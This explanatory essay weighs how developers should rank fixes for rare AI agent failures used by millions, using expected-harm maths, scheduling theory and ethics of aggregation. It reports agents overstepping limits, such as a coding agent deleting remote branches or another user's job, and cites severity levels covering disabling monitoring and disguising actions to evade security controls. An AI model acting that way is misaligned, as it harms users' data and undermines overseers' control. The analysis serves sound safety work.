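# Weighing small AI agent failures when millions of people use the same agent

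## What changes when one agent runs for millions of users

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools so that it can carry out a task as well as answer questions about it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes systems that can take on a job of several steps from a user and then, without further help, use outside software, inspect files, run commands, and create or change documents and code.

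An agent can also use any of those abilities to do something the user did not want. An agent overreaches when, on an ordinary and harmless request, it takes an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. For example, an agent asked to tidy a project folder might also delete a file outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several real cases, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code), and it issued a delete command for branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

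Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. Both are overreaches, and a user who has lost a file will probably not care which one caused it. Attacks, such as hidden instructions in a web page that hijack the agent, are different because the situation is not ordinary, even though the user's request is harmless.

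A team that finds an overreach in testing has roughly five options. It can hold the release, which also delays the new version's improvements. It can train the model further, as OpenAI did for a related problem, agents that overwrite a user's data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had shipped earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwrites, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them without it. The team can add a safeguard outside the model, such as a check that runs before any destructive command. It can release now and patch later. Or it can release the model, count the overreaches in real use, and act if there are more than expected.

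Asking the user to approve each risky step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the testers' refusal rate is low enough that a team should not rely on users to catch an agent's overreach.

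All of these options except watching take engineering time or delay something useful, and a team usually knows of many flaws at once. So the team has to rank the flaws, and it is hard to decide where a small, rare overreach belongs when the agent has millions of users.

### How large the numbers are

OpenAI's agents show how many people can use the same agent and how quickly that number can grow. On 2 June 2026, the coding agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office tasks, together had more than 10 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By OpenAI's developer conference at the end of September, the combined figure was over 35 million, according to the Chinese technology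 news site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products, which leaves plenty of room for growth.

Growth like this affects the order in which failures need fixing. The number of users grew about 3.5-fold between late July and late September. If sessions per user held steady, a failure with a constant rate would have produced about 3.5 times as many events at the end of that period as at the start. A team that decided in July that the fix could wait would have been judging a much smaller problem.

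These are counts of people, but the number of sessions matters most for failures. A session is one continuous piece of work by the agent for one user. The two counts can differ because one user can run several sessions at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

### From three test failures to a daily count

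Take an invented agent. Its developer runs it through 2,000 trials, each trial being one run on one test scenario, and sees 3 overreaches. That is 0.15% of trials. Once released, the agent will run 10 million sessions a day. (This is a realistic volume: 35 million weekly users with two sessions a week each would produce exactly that.)

The expected number of overreaches is N × p, where N is the number of sessions and p is the chance of an overreach in each. Here, 10,000,000 sessions a day × 0.0015 gives 15,000 overreaches a day, or about 5.5 million a year.

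This calculation assumes that the agent overreaches in 0.15% of real sessions because it did so in 0.15% of trials, and that assumption is the part that most needs testing. The developer may have written the scenarios because they were likely to provoke trouble, in which case real sessions would go wrong less often. The count of 3 is also small, and could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. Any error in p changes the answer by the same proportion, so if the true rate in use is a tenth of the test rate, the agent overreaches 1,500 times a day.

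The second formula gives a single user's chance of at least one overreach. If sessions are independent and each has a chance p of an overreach, the chance that n sessions all pass without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For somebody who runs 500 sessions a year, about two each working day, this comes to 1 − 0.9985^500, or about 53%. About 17% of such users would have at least two. A lighter user with two sessions a week has about a 14% chance of at least one over the year.

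At the same 0.15% failure rate, the developer saw the failure three times, a regular user will more likely than not encounter it within a year, and it happens somewhere about every six seconds.

The two formulas rest on different assumptions. The expected count holds even if the chance of an overreach varies a lot between sessions or the failures come in clusters, as long as p is the true average. The formula for a single user requires every session to carry the same chance, independently of the others. Suppose the overreach happens only to the 1% of users who keep their files in some unusual layout, and occurs in 15% of their sessions. If everyone uses the agent equally often, the average is still 0.15% and the daily count is still 15,000. But among people with 500 sessions a year, the share who encounter the failure drops from 53% to 1%, and that 1% encounter it repeatedly. A team would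 probably want to respond quite differently to failures concentrated in a small group than to failures spread evenly across users.

Large volume also exposes failures that ordinary tests would miss. A failure that occurs in one in 10 million sessions would almost certainly not appear in 2,000 trials, but it would happen about once a day in an agent that runs 10 million sessions a day.

### Rates per action, per turn, per session and per user

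A percentage like 0.15% means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. Developers use at least four units: actions, turns, sessions and users. An action is a single step by the agent, such as running one command or editing one file. A turn is one user message and what the agent does in response. A session contains one or more turns, and a user may have several sessions in a given period.

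Published figures use different units, sometimes for the same product. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, according to Anthropic. The second figure is 25 times the first, but counting by session instead of by action can produce a gap that wide. At 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. This doesn't show that the two rates are equivalent, because they come from different traffic and Gusto's also includes correct blocks.

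OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its GPT-5.6 models, would violate its harassment policy. A ten-turn conversation would then have at most an 86 in 100,000 chance of containing at least one violation. The real figure is probably lower, because a user who gets one harassing reply may well ask for another, so violations are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

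Suppose the invented agent has 35 million users who each run two sessions a week, and that a session averages 5 turns and 40 actions. The table gives the daily count for each possible meaning of the 0.15%.

| If 0.15% is the rate per... | Units per day | Expected count per day |
|---|---|---|
| action | 400 million | 600,000 overreaches |
| turn | 50 million | 75,000 overreaches |
| session | 10 million | 15,000 overreaches |
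| user per week | 5 million | 7,500 users hit |

The top row is 80 times the bottom one. An error like this is easy to make because a trial may not correspond to a session. If each test scenario covers a single short request and real sessions contain five, then 3 failures in 2,000 trials is closer to a rate per turn than per session, and the face-value estimate should be 75,000 a day.

Failure rates also depend on which sessions are counted. Anthropic compared sessions in which users approved the agent's actions by hand with sessions in auto mode, but included only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the first group and 2.4% of the second. These percentages are good evidence of how the two modes compare among flagged sessions, but they provide very little evidence of how often either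 goes wrong overall. Applying the 2.4% to all 10 million daily sessions of the invented agent would wrongly give 240,000 serious harms a day. If the pipeline flagged one session in a thousand (an invented figure) and missed no serious harm, the answer would be 240 a day.

### Two scales for how bad an overreach is

Counting overreaches gives each one equal weight, so developers also grade severity, meaning how bad a single occurrence is. Two scales from the summer of 2026 grade it differently.

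The scale in OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 runs from 0 to 4. Level 3 is misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. The examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol behave this way, and only artificial tests of the monitoring system had ever triggered level 4.

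Anthropic's scale, from August, grades harm from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a live system that a business depends on, such as deleting rows from a production database. A 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking its entire source code. Anthropic separately grades how explicitly the user asked for the action, also from 0 to 10, to distinguish a deletion the user ordered from one the agent came up with.

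The same event can score very differently on the two scales. If an agent leaked a company's source code by mistake, that would be a 10 on Anthropic's scale but most naturally a 3 on OpenAI's, since there was no wider plan behind it. An agent that took a trivial and reversible step as part of some larger scheme of its own would score a 4 on OpenAI's scale and close to 0 on Anthropic's. The scores differ because OpenAI's top level depends on what the behaviour reveals about the model, while Anthropic's depends on the size of the loss. A score of 3 therefore does not mean the same thing at both companies, and OpenAI warns that its levels are not directly comparable even with those in its own earlier system cards.

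The scores also can't be meaningfully multiplied. Anthropic's definitions don't make a 7 seven times as bad as a 1, and a damaged production database is surely much more than seven times as bad as a lost scratch file. To add up harm across many sessions, a team needs a measure such as hours or money lost.

Neither number measures how many people are affected. Anthropic's 10 comes closest because it covers a whole company, but it doesn't distinguish between one company and a thousand. Deleting the file in the tidying example might score a 1 or a 2 if the user has a backup, and the score would be the same whether it happened once in a laboratory or 15,000 times a day.

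## The case for ranking fixes by expected harm

The simplest way to rank fixes is to estimate how much harm each flaw will do across all users and start with the fix that prevents the most. On this view, an hour lost by one person counts the same as ten minutes lost by each of six people. A flaw that does each user very little harm can therefore rank first if enough users run into it.

Users would have a good reason to accept this ranking, because nobody knows before release whose session will go wrong. If people use the agent about equally often and its flaws affect them at random, the order of fixes that minimizes total loss also minimizes each user's expected loss. No user would then have a reason, in advance, to ask for a different order, at least if the losses are small enough that people don't much mind the risk.

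### Many people at a small risk

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the medical version of this argument in 1981 and 1985. He pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk, who are the patients doctors tend to look for and treat. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and so had 51% of the births with Down's syndrome, compared with 13% for mothers aged 40 and over.

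The same pattern appears in dementia. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population sample for 29 years and concluded that most future cases will occur in people at normal risk.

One consequence, which Rose called the prevention paradox, is that a measure that does a lot of good for a population may offer very little to any one person in it. Suppose each of the invented agent's 15,000 daily overreaches costs the user $5, the value of ten minutes spent restoring a file at $30 an hour. The total is $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year, which works out to 78 cents a year for each of the 35 million users. Hardly anyone would pay for the fix or switch products for lack of it, so a team that waits for complaints could easily leave the problem alone.

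*Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) defends prevention that lowers each person's risk only slightly, even when it competes with treating people who are already ill. If 300 million people each have their risk of death cut by 1 in 10 million, about 30 fewer people die. Yet 1 in 10 million is roughly the risk an average American accepts on one car trip, so nobody would notice the benefit.

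Kelleher discusses a thought experiment by the ethicist Tony Hope about why the size of each person's share of a risk can mislead. Rescuers set out to reach a trapped miner. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a party of 100, but a 1 in 10,000 chance in a party of 100,000. Every rescuer would rather join the large party, but that party would lose about ten people to save one, while the small party would probably lose nobody.

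Kelleher thinks the analogy with health policy is incomplete. The rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a health service that declines to fund a preventive drug leaves an existing risk in place, and many people think harming somebody is worse than failing to help. This difference is much smaller for an AI agent because the developer's own product deletes the files. A user exposed to an unfixed overreach is therefore closer to Hope's rescuer than to the patient who goes without the drug.

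*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* explains that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise in that group. Rose's argument therefore doesn't mean that the large group always takes priority, and the team has to calculate the expected harm each time.

Applying Rose's reasoning to the agent also needs its own defence, because Rose compared different risks of the same outcome, whereas a team ranking flaws has to compare different outcomes. If the outcomes are a $5 loss and a $2,000 loss, the team must assume that 400 of the first are as bad as one of the second. Adding up small harms this way seems fine for money and working hours, since a developer can usually compensate users for them. Some philosophers reject it as a general principle because it implies that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death.

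### Building the estimate term by term

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1977 *Policy on establishing priorities for Commission action* is a useful guide to what the estimate should include. The Commission has far more hazardous products to deal with than its staff can handle, so it also has to decide which to address first. Its two major criteria are the frequency and severity of injuries. It also considers exposure, meaning how many units consumers own, how often they use them, and how likely typical use is to bring them into contact with the hazard. The Commission has continued to cite the policy when explaining how it ranks projects.

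For an agent, the basic formula is:

expected harm per day = N × p × s

N is the deployment volume, the number of sessions per day, which is 10 million for the invented agent.

p is the deployment rate, the share of real sessions in which the failure occurs. It helps to split this into two parts: the share of sessions in which the conditions for the failure are present (the exposure), and the chance of failure when they are. In the earlier example of the unusual file layout, the exposure is 1% and the chance of failure is 15%, so p is 0.15%. A team that tests only unusual layouts will see the 15%, and has to multiply by the exposure before it can use the number.

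s is the average severity of one occurrence, in dollars or hours. The average has to include the rare expensive cases. If 99% of overreaches cost $1 and 1% cost $401, the average is still $5, though a team that looked at a handful of them would probably put it at $1.

The ranking also needs a fourth term, f, the share of the harm that the fix would remove. The Commission also uses this criterion, giving priority to hazards according to how much injury its own action can reasonably be expected to prevent. The harm prevented per day is N × p × s × f. If a fix stops 80% of the invented agent's overreaches, it prevents $60,000 of harm a day, which is the figure to compare with those for other fixes.

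N is the same for every flaw that can occur in any session of the agent, so it cancels when a team compares two of them. A tenfold rise in use makes each of these flaws ten times as costly and leaves their order unchanged. Volume does affect how fixing flaws ranks against other uses of the engineers' time. Suppose the team costs $10,000 a day and needs 10 days to fix the overreach, for a total of $100,000. At 10 million sessions a day, the fix pays for itself in under two days. At 10,000 sessions a day, the overreach costs users only $75 a day, and the fix would take more than three and a half years to pay off.

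The Commission's policy gives more support for considering these factors than for multiplying them. The Commission declines to set priorities on preliminary cost-benefit comparisons alone and warns against relying on single numbers. It also gives extra weight to risks to children, the elderly and the disabled, and to risks that consumers could not have foreseen. The formula can mostly account for vulnerability through a higher rate or severity, but it leaves out foreseeability. That clearly matters for overreach, since someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder has no reason to expect it to delete anything outside that folder.

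Under another of the Commission's criteria, which also applies to an agent before release, a product that has caused few injuries so far can still deserve priority if there is reason to expect many later. The three overreaches in 2,000 trials have hurt nobody yet, so the case for acting on them rests entirely on such a forecast.

### Adding engineering time

The order of fixes should depend on how long each one takes as well as how much daily harm the flaw does, because flaws go on doing harm until they are fixed. The Commission partly accounts for this by favouring hazards it can address with fewer resources, other things equal. Scheduling theory gives an exact rule for combining harm and repair time.

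The invented agent's overreach, issue A, causes 15,000 events a day at $5 each, or $75,000 a day, and takes 10 days to fix. Issue B, a rarer failure in which the agent damages a live database, causes 20 events a day at $2,000 each, or $40,000 a day, and takes 2 days to fix. One team fixes one issue at a time, and all of an issue's harm stops on the day the team finishes the fix.

| Order | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
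|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 12 days × $75,000 = $900,000 | 2 days × $40,000 = $80,000 | $980,000 |
| A first | 10 days × $75,000 = $750,000 | 12 days × $40,000 = $480,000 | $1,230,000 |

Fixing B first reduces total harm by $250,000, even though A does nearly twice as much harm per day. Users avoid 10 days of harm from B ($400,000) but bear 2 extra days of harm from A ($150,000).

The general rule goes back to *Various optimizers for single-stage production* (Smith, 1956). It ranks issues by their daily harm divided by the days needed to fix them, highest first. Here A scores $75,000 / 10 = 7,500 and B scores $40,000 / 2 = 20,000.

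Lenstra and Shmoys (2020) give a short proof in *Elements of Scheduling*. Each failure in the queue does w harm per day until it is fixed, and takes d days to fix. If i comes just before j, swapping them changes only their own completion dates, because the pair still finishes at the same time. The swap prevents w_j × d_i of harm and adds w_i × d_j, so it reduces total harm exactly when w_j/d_j is greater than w_i/d_i. Any queue not ordered from highest w/d to lowest contains at least one neighbouring pair worth swapping. Repeated swaps lead to that order, and no other order does better.

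A team that always fixed the most severe issue first would also have started with B. But if B's fix took 6 days, B's ratio would fall to about 6,700 and A should go first. That team would still start with B, because each B event does 400 times as much harm as an A event.

Under this rule, it also helps to split a slow fix into a quick partial one and a slower remainder. Suppose a check outside the model would take 2 days and stop 60% of A's harm, and further training would take another 8 days and stop the rest. The check has a ratio of $45,000 / 2 = 22,500, so it goes ahead of B. The training has a ratio of $30,000 / 8 = 3,750, so it goes last. Total harm over the 12 days falls from $980,000 to $610,000. This is a good argument for stopgaps such as OpenAI's extra prompting against overwrites.

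The rule adapts fairly well to the complications of real queues, such as new issues arriving while the team is busy. Lenstra and Shmoys note that interrupting a job brings no benefit if all the jobs are known at the start, but that it can help when jobs arrive later. If the team discovers B four days into fixing A, A has 6 days left and a ratio of 12,500, so the team should switch. If it discovers B seven days in, A's ratio is 25,000 and the team should finish A.

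Use can also grow while the team works. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's rule to some costs that change over time. If the harm from every issue grows at the same daily rate r, the right score becomes w / (1 − e^(−rd)), by the same swapping argument. OpenAI's agents gained users at about 1.8% a day between late July and late September. At that rate, B's score is about 2.5 times A's, compared with 2.7 times when use is constant. Growth affects the order more if one issue belongs to a feature that is spreading faster than the rest of the product.

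Several teams may work in parallel, with only a rough idea of how long each fix will take. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a project summary from Georgia Tech, reports that Smith's rule with expected times is nearly optimal in that setting.

### When the numbers are wrong

Ranking fixes by expected harm depends on estimates, and estimates of very low rates are often poor. Issue B occurs in 2 of every million sessions, so the 2,000 trials would almost certainly have missed it. The figure of 20 events a day must therefore come from another source, such as users' reports. If the true number is 5 a day, the team should have fixed A first.

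A range is more useful than a single figure, so the table shows the two totals for different true values of B, with everything else held fixed.

| True B events per day | Total harm, B first | Total harm, A first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| 5 | $920,000 | $870,000 |
| 7.5 | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| 20 | $980,000 | $1,230,000 |
| 60 | $1,140,000 | $2,190,000 |

The break-even point is 7.5 events a day. If B happens less often than that, starting with B is a mistake, but it costs the team at most 2 days of A's harm, or $150,000. The loss from wrongly starting with A keeps growing with B's rate, and at 60 events a day it exceeds $1 million. So if the team can't narrow the range, it should probably do B's 2-day fix first.

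The same check works for A. B stays first unless A causes more than 40,000 events a day, which is 0.4% of sessions. Three failures in 2,000 trials do not quite rule out a rate that high.

The swap formula shows that a small error can reverse two issues only if their ratios are close, in which case the wrong order adds little harm. Larger errors can do more damage. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) bounds that damage for a single machine. It measures the error in a set of time estimates by α, the largest factor by which any estimate is too low multiplied by the largest factor by which any is too high. Sorting the queue by the estimates gives a total at most √α times the best possible, and no deterministic method can guarantee better.

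Ayalon and Cohen studied errors in durations, but the order depends only on the ratio of daily harm to duration, so the same bound covers errors in daily harm. If every ratio is right to within a factor of two in either direction, α is 4 and the total harm is at most double the minimum, which is tolerable. If some ratios are ten times too high and others ten times too low, α is 100 and the bound is ten times the minimum, which is not very reassuring. The rule therefore works with rough estimates, but a team with very uncertain rates should spend some time measuring them before relying on the ranking.

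The team can rank the fixes without agreeing that a damaged database is worth exactly $2,000. No measurement will settle that figure, and the Commission, too, treats severity as a judgment. B goes first as long as a B event costs more than $750, so people who put the figure at $1,000 and at $5,000 can agree on what to do. If they disagree about whether it exceeds $750, the team at least knows which judgment decides the order. Ranking by instinct doesn't avoid that judgment, because anybody who puts B above A has already made a similar comparison without writing it down.

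Unreported harm is harder to deal with, because a queue built from user reports understates the flaws that people don't notice. The undercount is probably largest for minor flaws. A user may not miss an old file for months, and may never connect its loss with the agent. The Commission's surveillance system also misses some injuries, and under its policy, staff estimate the likely number in areas where they know the system undercounts. A developer can similarly estimate the true number of failures by dividing the number of reports by the share of failures that users report. If the 20 daily B events are all reports, and users report between a fifth and four fifths of such failures, the true number is between 25 and 100 a day. B stays first throughout that range. An equal undercount of both issues would not change their order either, but the team should correct only B's figure, because A's comes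 from trials, which don't depend on user reports.

Finally, a fix can itself do harm. Rose gave the example of a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug for lowering cholesterol. The treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though fatal complications occurred in only about 1 patient in 1,000 each year. When each person gains little from a preventive measure, even a very small risk of side effects can outweigh the benefit.

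For an agent, the equivalent is a needless request for confirmation. Suppose the developer makes the agent ask before every destructive action, and this happens in one session in ten. Users then see 1 million prompts a day. At 10 seconds each and $30 an hour, the prompts cost users about $83,000 a day, more than the $75,000 cost of the overreach. Testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If this agent's users did no better, the prompts would prevent only about $10,000 of harm a day.

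A narrower check could still be worthwhile. If the agent asked only before deleting something outside the folder the user had named, the prompt might appear in one session in 500. That would cost users about $1,700 a day, leaving a net benefit of about $8,500 a day even at the testers' refusal rate. The team should subtract a fix's costs before dividing by the days of work, and drop any fix whose net benefit is negative, however bad the flaw it addresses.

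## The case for fixing the worst possible outcomes first

A team could instead rank flaws by the worst outcome each could plausibly have for any user, however rare. It would then fix every flaw that could ruin someone before fixing the invented agent's file-loss flaw, even if the lost files did more harm in total.

A third flaw shows how far the two rankings can differ. Suppose that in one session in 100 billion, issue C makes the agent destroy a company's records so thoroughly that the company closes, at a loss of $50 million. At 10 million sessions a day, this would happen about once every 27 years, so the expected harm is only $5,000 a day. Issue C ranks first by worst outcome, but by expected harm it falls well behind issue A, the lost files ($75,000 a day), and issue B, the damaged databases ($40,000 a day).

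People who would put C first can argue that some losses are permanent, that rare disasters are hard to measure, or that it is fairer to give priority to whoever suffers most. A team can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and each supports different changes to the queue.

### Losses that nobody can undo

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case for caution on ruin, a loss that rules out recovery. Its standard example is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Anyone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end, even if each bet looks reasonable by itself. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per bet, the risk of ruin is 63% after 10,000 bets and over 99% after 50,000.

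They measure harm by both the extent of the destruction and how long it lasts. By this measure, harm that lasts forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Taleb and colleagues reserve this argument for ruin, meaning damage that is both irreversible and systemic, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local. The closure of one company, for example, is a disaster for the people in it, but other companies carry on. Without the limit to ruin, every file an agent lost for good would count as an infinite harm. None of A, B and C meets this definition of ruin.

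One reason given in the previous section for adding up small losses is that a developer can usually compensate users. But no payment can bring back the only copy of someone's family photographs, so the team should count a permanent loss as worse than its market price.

Irreversibility also affects timing. Releasing the agent and counting overreaches in real use works well if users can recover what they lose. If they can't, the evidence comes from permanent losses to the first users. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to add a safeguard before release, even for a flaw that isn't the highest priority.

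The best safeguard may be one that prevents the permanent outcome without changing the failure rate. For true ruin, Taleb and colleagues recommend changing the available actions so that ruin is no longer possible. A developer could do something similar by having the agent's delete command move files to a bin for 30 days. The agent would still overreach 15,000 times a day, but most users who noticed within a month could get their files back.

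### Rare losses that tests miss

Even a team that accepts expected harm as the right measure may badly underestimate it, because a few very large losses can make up most of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed. Taleb and colleagues compare body weight with wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. The damage from a wrongly deleted file is probably more like wealth, since the same command can remove a scratch file or a company's only customer list.

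Suppose that 9,999 in every 10,000 of issue A's overreaches cost $5, as before, but the remaining one costs $500,000. The true average is then $55, of which $50 comes from the rare case. The daily harm is $825,000 instead of $75,000, and about 91% of it comes from one or two sessions.

The developer's tests would almost certainly miss this. There is a 99.97% chance that all 3 overreaches in the 2,000 trials were ordinary ones, in which case the team would put the average at $5, which is 11 times too low. Even if the team graded 1,000 real overreaches, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no expensive one and a 9% chance of seeing exactly one, which would put its estimate at $505, about nine times too high. The estimates would average out to the correct figure across many teams, but any single team's estimate would probably be far too low. A team would need to grade about 30,000 overreaches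 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one expensive case.

This mistake can put the queue in the wrong order. At $5 per overreach, Smith's rule put B's two-day fix ahead of A's ten-day fix. At $55, A's ratio of daily harm to days of work is 82,500, compared with 20,000 for B, so A should go first. Both rankings use expected harm, but the second uses a better estimate of it. Heavy tails are therefore little reason to stop multiplying rates by severities, but they are a reason to search for the worst cases directly, for instance by asking what a stray deletion could destroy for different kinds of user.

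A customer can't lose much more than everything they have, so the average loss is finite, even if it is hard to measure. The argument would be stronger if the losses had no finite average, as with some very heavy-tailed distributions.

Expected shortfall, a measure from financial risk management, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, so it falls between the overall average and the worst case. For a failure that affects only 0.15% of sessions, that range is too broad, so the team might instead average over the worst one session in a million, which is ten sessions a day at this agent's volume. The table treats each flaw separately.

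| Flaw | Expected harm per day | Average loss in the worst one in a million sessions | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if every loss is $5 | $75,000 | $5 | $5 |
| A, with rare $500,000 losses | $825,000 | about $75,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $40,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| C | $5,000 | $500 | $50 million |

If A has no expensive cases, ranking by expected harm gives the order A, B, C, ranking by worst outcome gives C, B, A, and ranking by expected shortfall gives B, C, A. C's expected shortfall is only $500 because C occurs in 1 in 100,000 of the worst sessions, which are the ones this measure averages over.

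If the team averages over all sessions, it gets the same ranking as by expected harm. As it narrows the average to a smaller share of the worst sessions, the ranking approaches the one by worst outcome. At the worst one in 10 million sessions, C's expected shortfall rises to $5,000 and C overtakes B. The mathematics doesn't determine which share the team should use. Expected shortfall also depends more on very rare losses than the average does, so a team can't calculate it from three test failures.

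### Whether lost minutes can outweigh a ruined life

Even if the team had perfect figures for every loss, some philosophers would object to adding them up. The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a worker called Jones. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, many people are watching, and Jones's injury won't get worse if he waits.

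Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. This fits his wider theory, contractualism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object to a principle only because of what it does to them. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs. Bertram doubts that the example matches most people's convictions.

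A strict ban on adding up different people's complaints leads to strange results when the individual losses are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case suggested by Derek Parfit, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. Comparing people one at a time favours sparing the one person. A team that compared users this way would fix a flaw that costs one user $2,001 before a flaw that costs a million users $2,000 each.

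*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) argues against the idea that small harms can never add up to a great one. Most people agree that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. A chain of such comparisons can run from a death, through severe mutilation and broken bones, down to a headache. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is better than some enormous number of headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either give up transitivity or find a step in the chain where no number of the slightly smaller harms could outweigh one of the larger.

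Norcross also argues that most people already accept tradeoffs of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt one. He considers several differences between this case and the headaches, including that nobody knows who the victims will be and that drivers choose to take the risk, and finds that none of them justifies treating the two cases differently. Deciding which software failures to fix first is more like setting a speed limit than like the transmitter room case, where the victim is known and already in pain.

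Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defends a view between these two. Many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, but would let the one die to save enough others from being permanently bedridden. His principle lets smaller claims add up only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

In a later paper, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes a test for which claims are strong enough to add up against a stronger one. A claim passes if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. Somebody facing paraplegia may use his own resources to prevent it rather than save a stranger's life, so cases of paraplegia can add up against a death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches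 can't add up in this way. In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64% gave this pair of answers and only about 5% thought enough headaches could outweigh a death. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence about the agent's users.

Under this test, nobody could reasonably protect ten minutes of their own time if that meant a stranger lost their livelihood. If issue C would leave people destitute, no number of minutes lost to A could outrank it. The test is less decisive for B, because a company that loses $2,000 and gets it back from the developer has hardly any claim left to weigh against those of A's users.

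One difficulty is that the order in which two flaws should be fixed can depend on a third. If A and B are the only flaws, A's small losses might add up to outweigh B's. But if a life-threatening flaw were also found, A's losses would become irrelevant and B could move ahead of A. An engineer would find it odd for a new bug report to reverse the order of two old ones. Voorhoeve acknowledges this objection and tries to answer it.

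A larger difficulty is that these examples mostly involve people who will certainly suffer, whereas users of an agent face small risks. Suppose a flaw ruins one user in every 100 million sessions. Somebody who runs 500 sessions a year has a 1 in 200,000 chance of ruin each year, and might gladly accept it for the time the agent saves. But at 10 million sessions a day across all users, the flaw ruins somebody about every ten days. Philosophers call it *ex ante* reasoning to consider each person's prospects beforehand, and *ex post* reasoning to consider what will actually happen to somebody. The previous section's argument that users would accept a ranking by expected harm was *ex ante*.

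Both the *ex ante* and *ex post* perspectives have awkward results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who dies in a traffic accident that was nobody's fault. *Ex post*, his complaint is far stronger than anybody's complaint about doing without a car, so contractualism seems to forbid driving. By the same reasoning, it would forbid releasing an agent to millions of people. Scanlon favoured *ex post* justification in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to *ex ante* or mixed views.

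Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a case that counts against the *ex ante* view. We can save either one man, Ted, or 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so on the *ex ante* view their claims may be too weak to count against Ted's, in which case we should save him. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong, and concludes that small risks of death count against a certain death.

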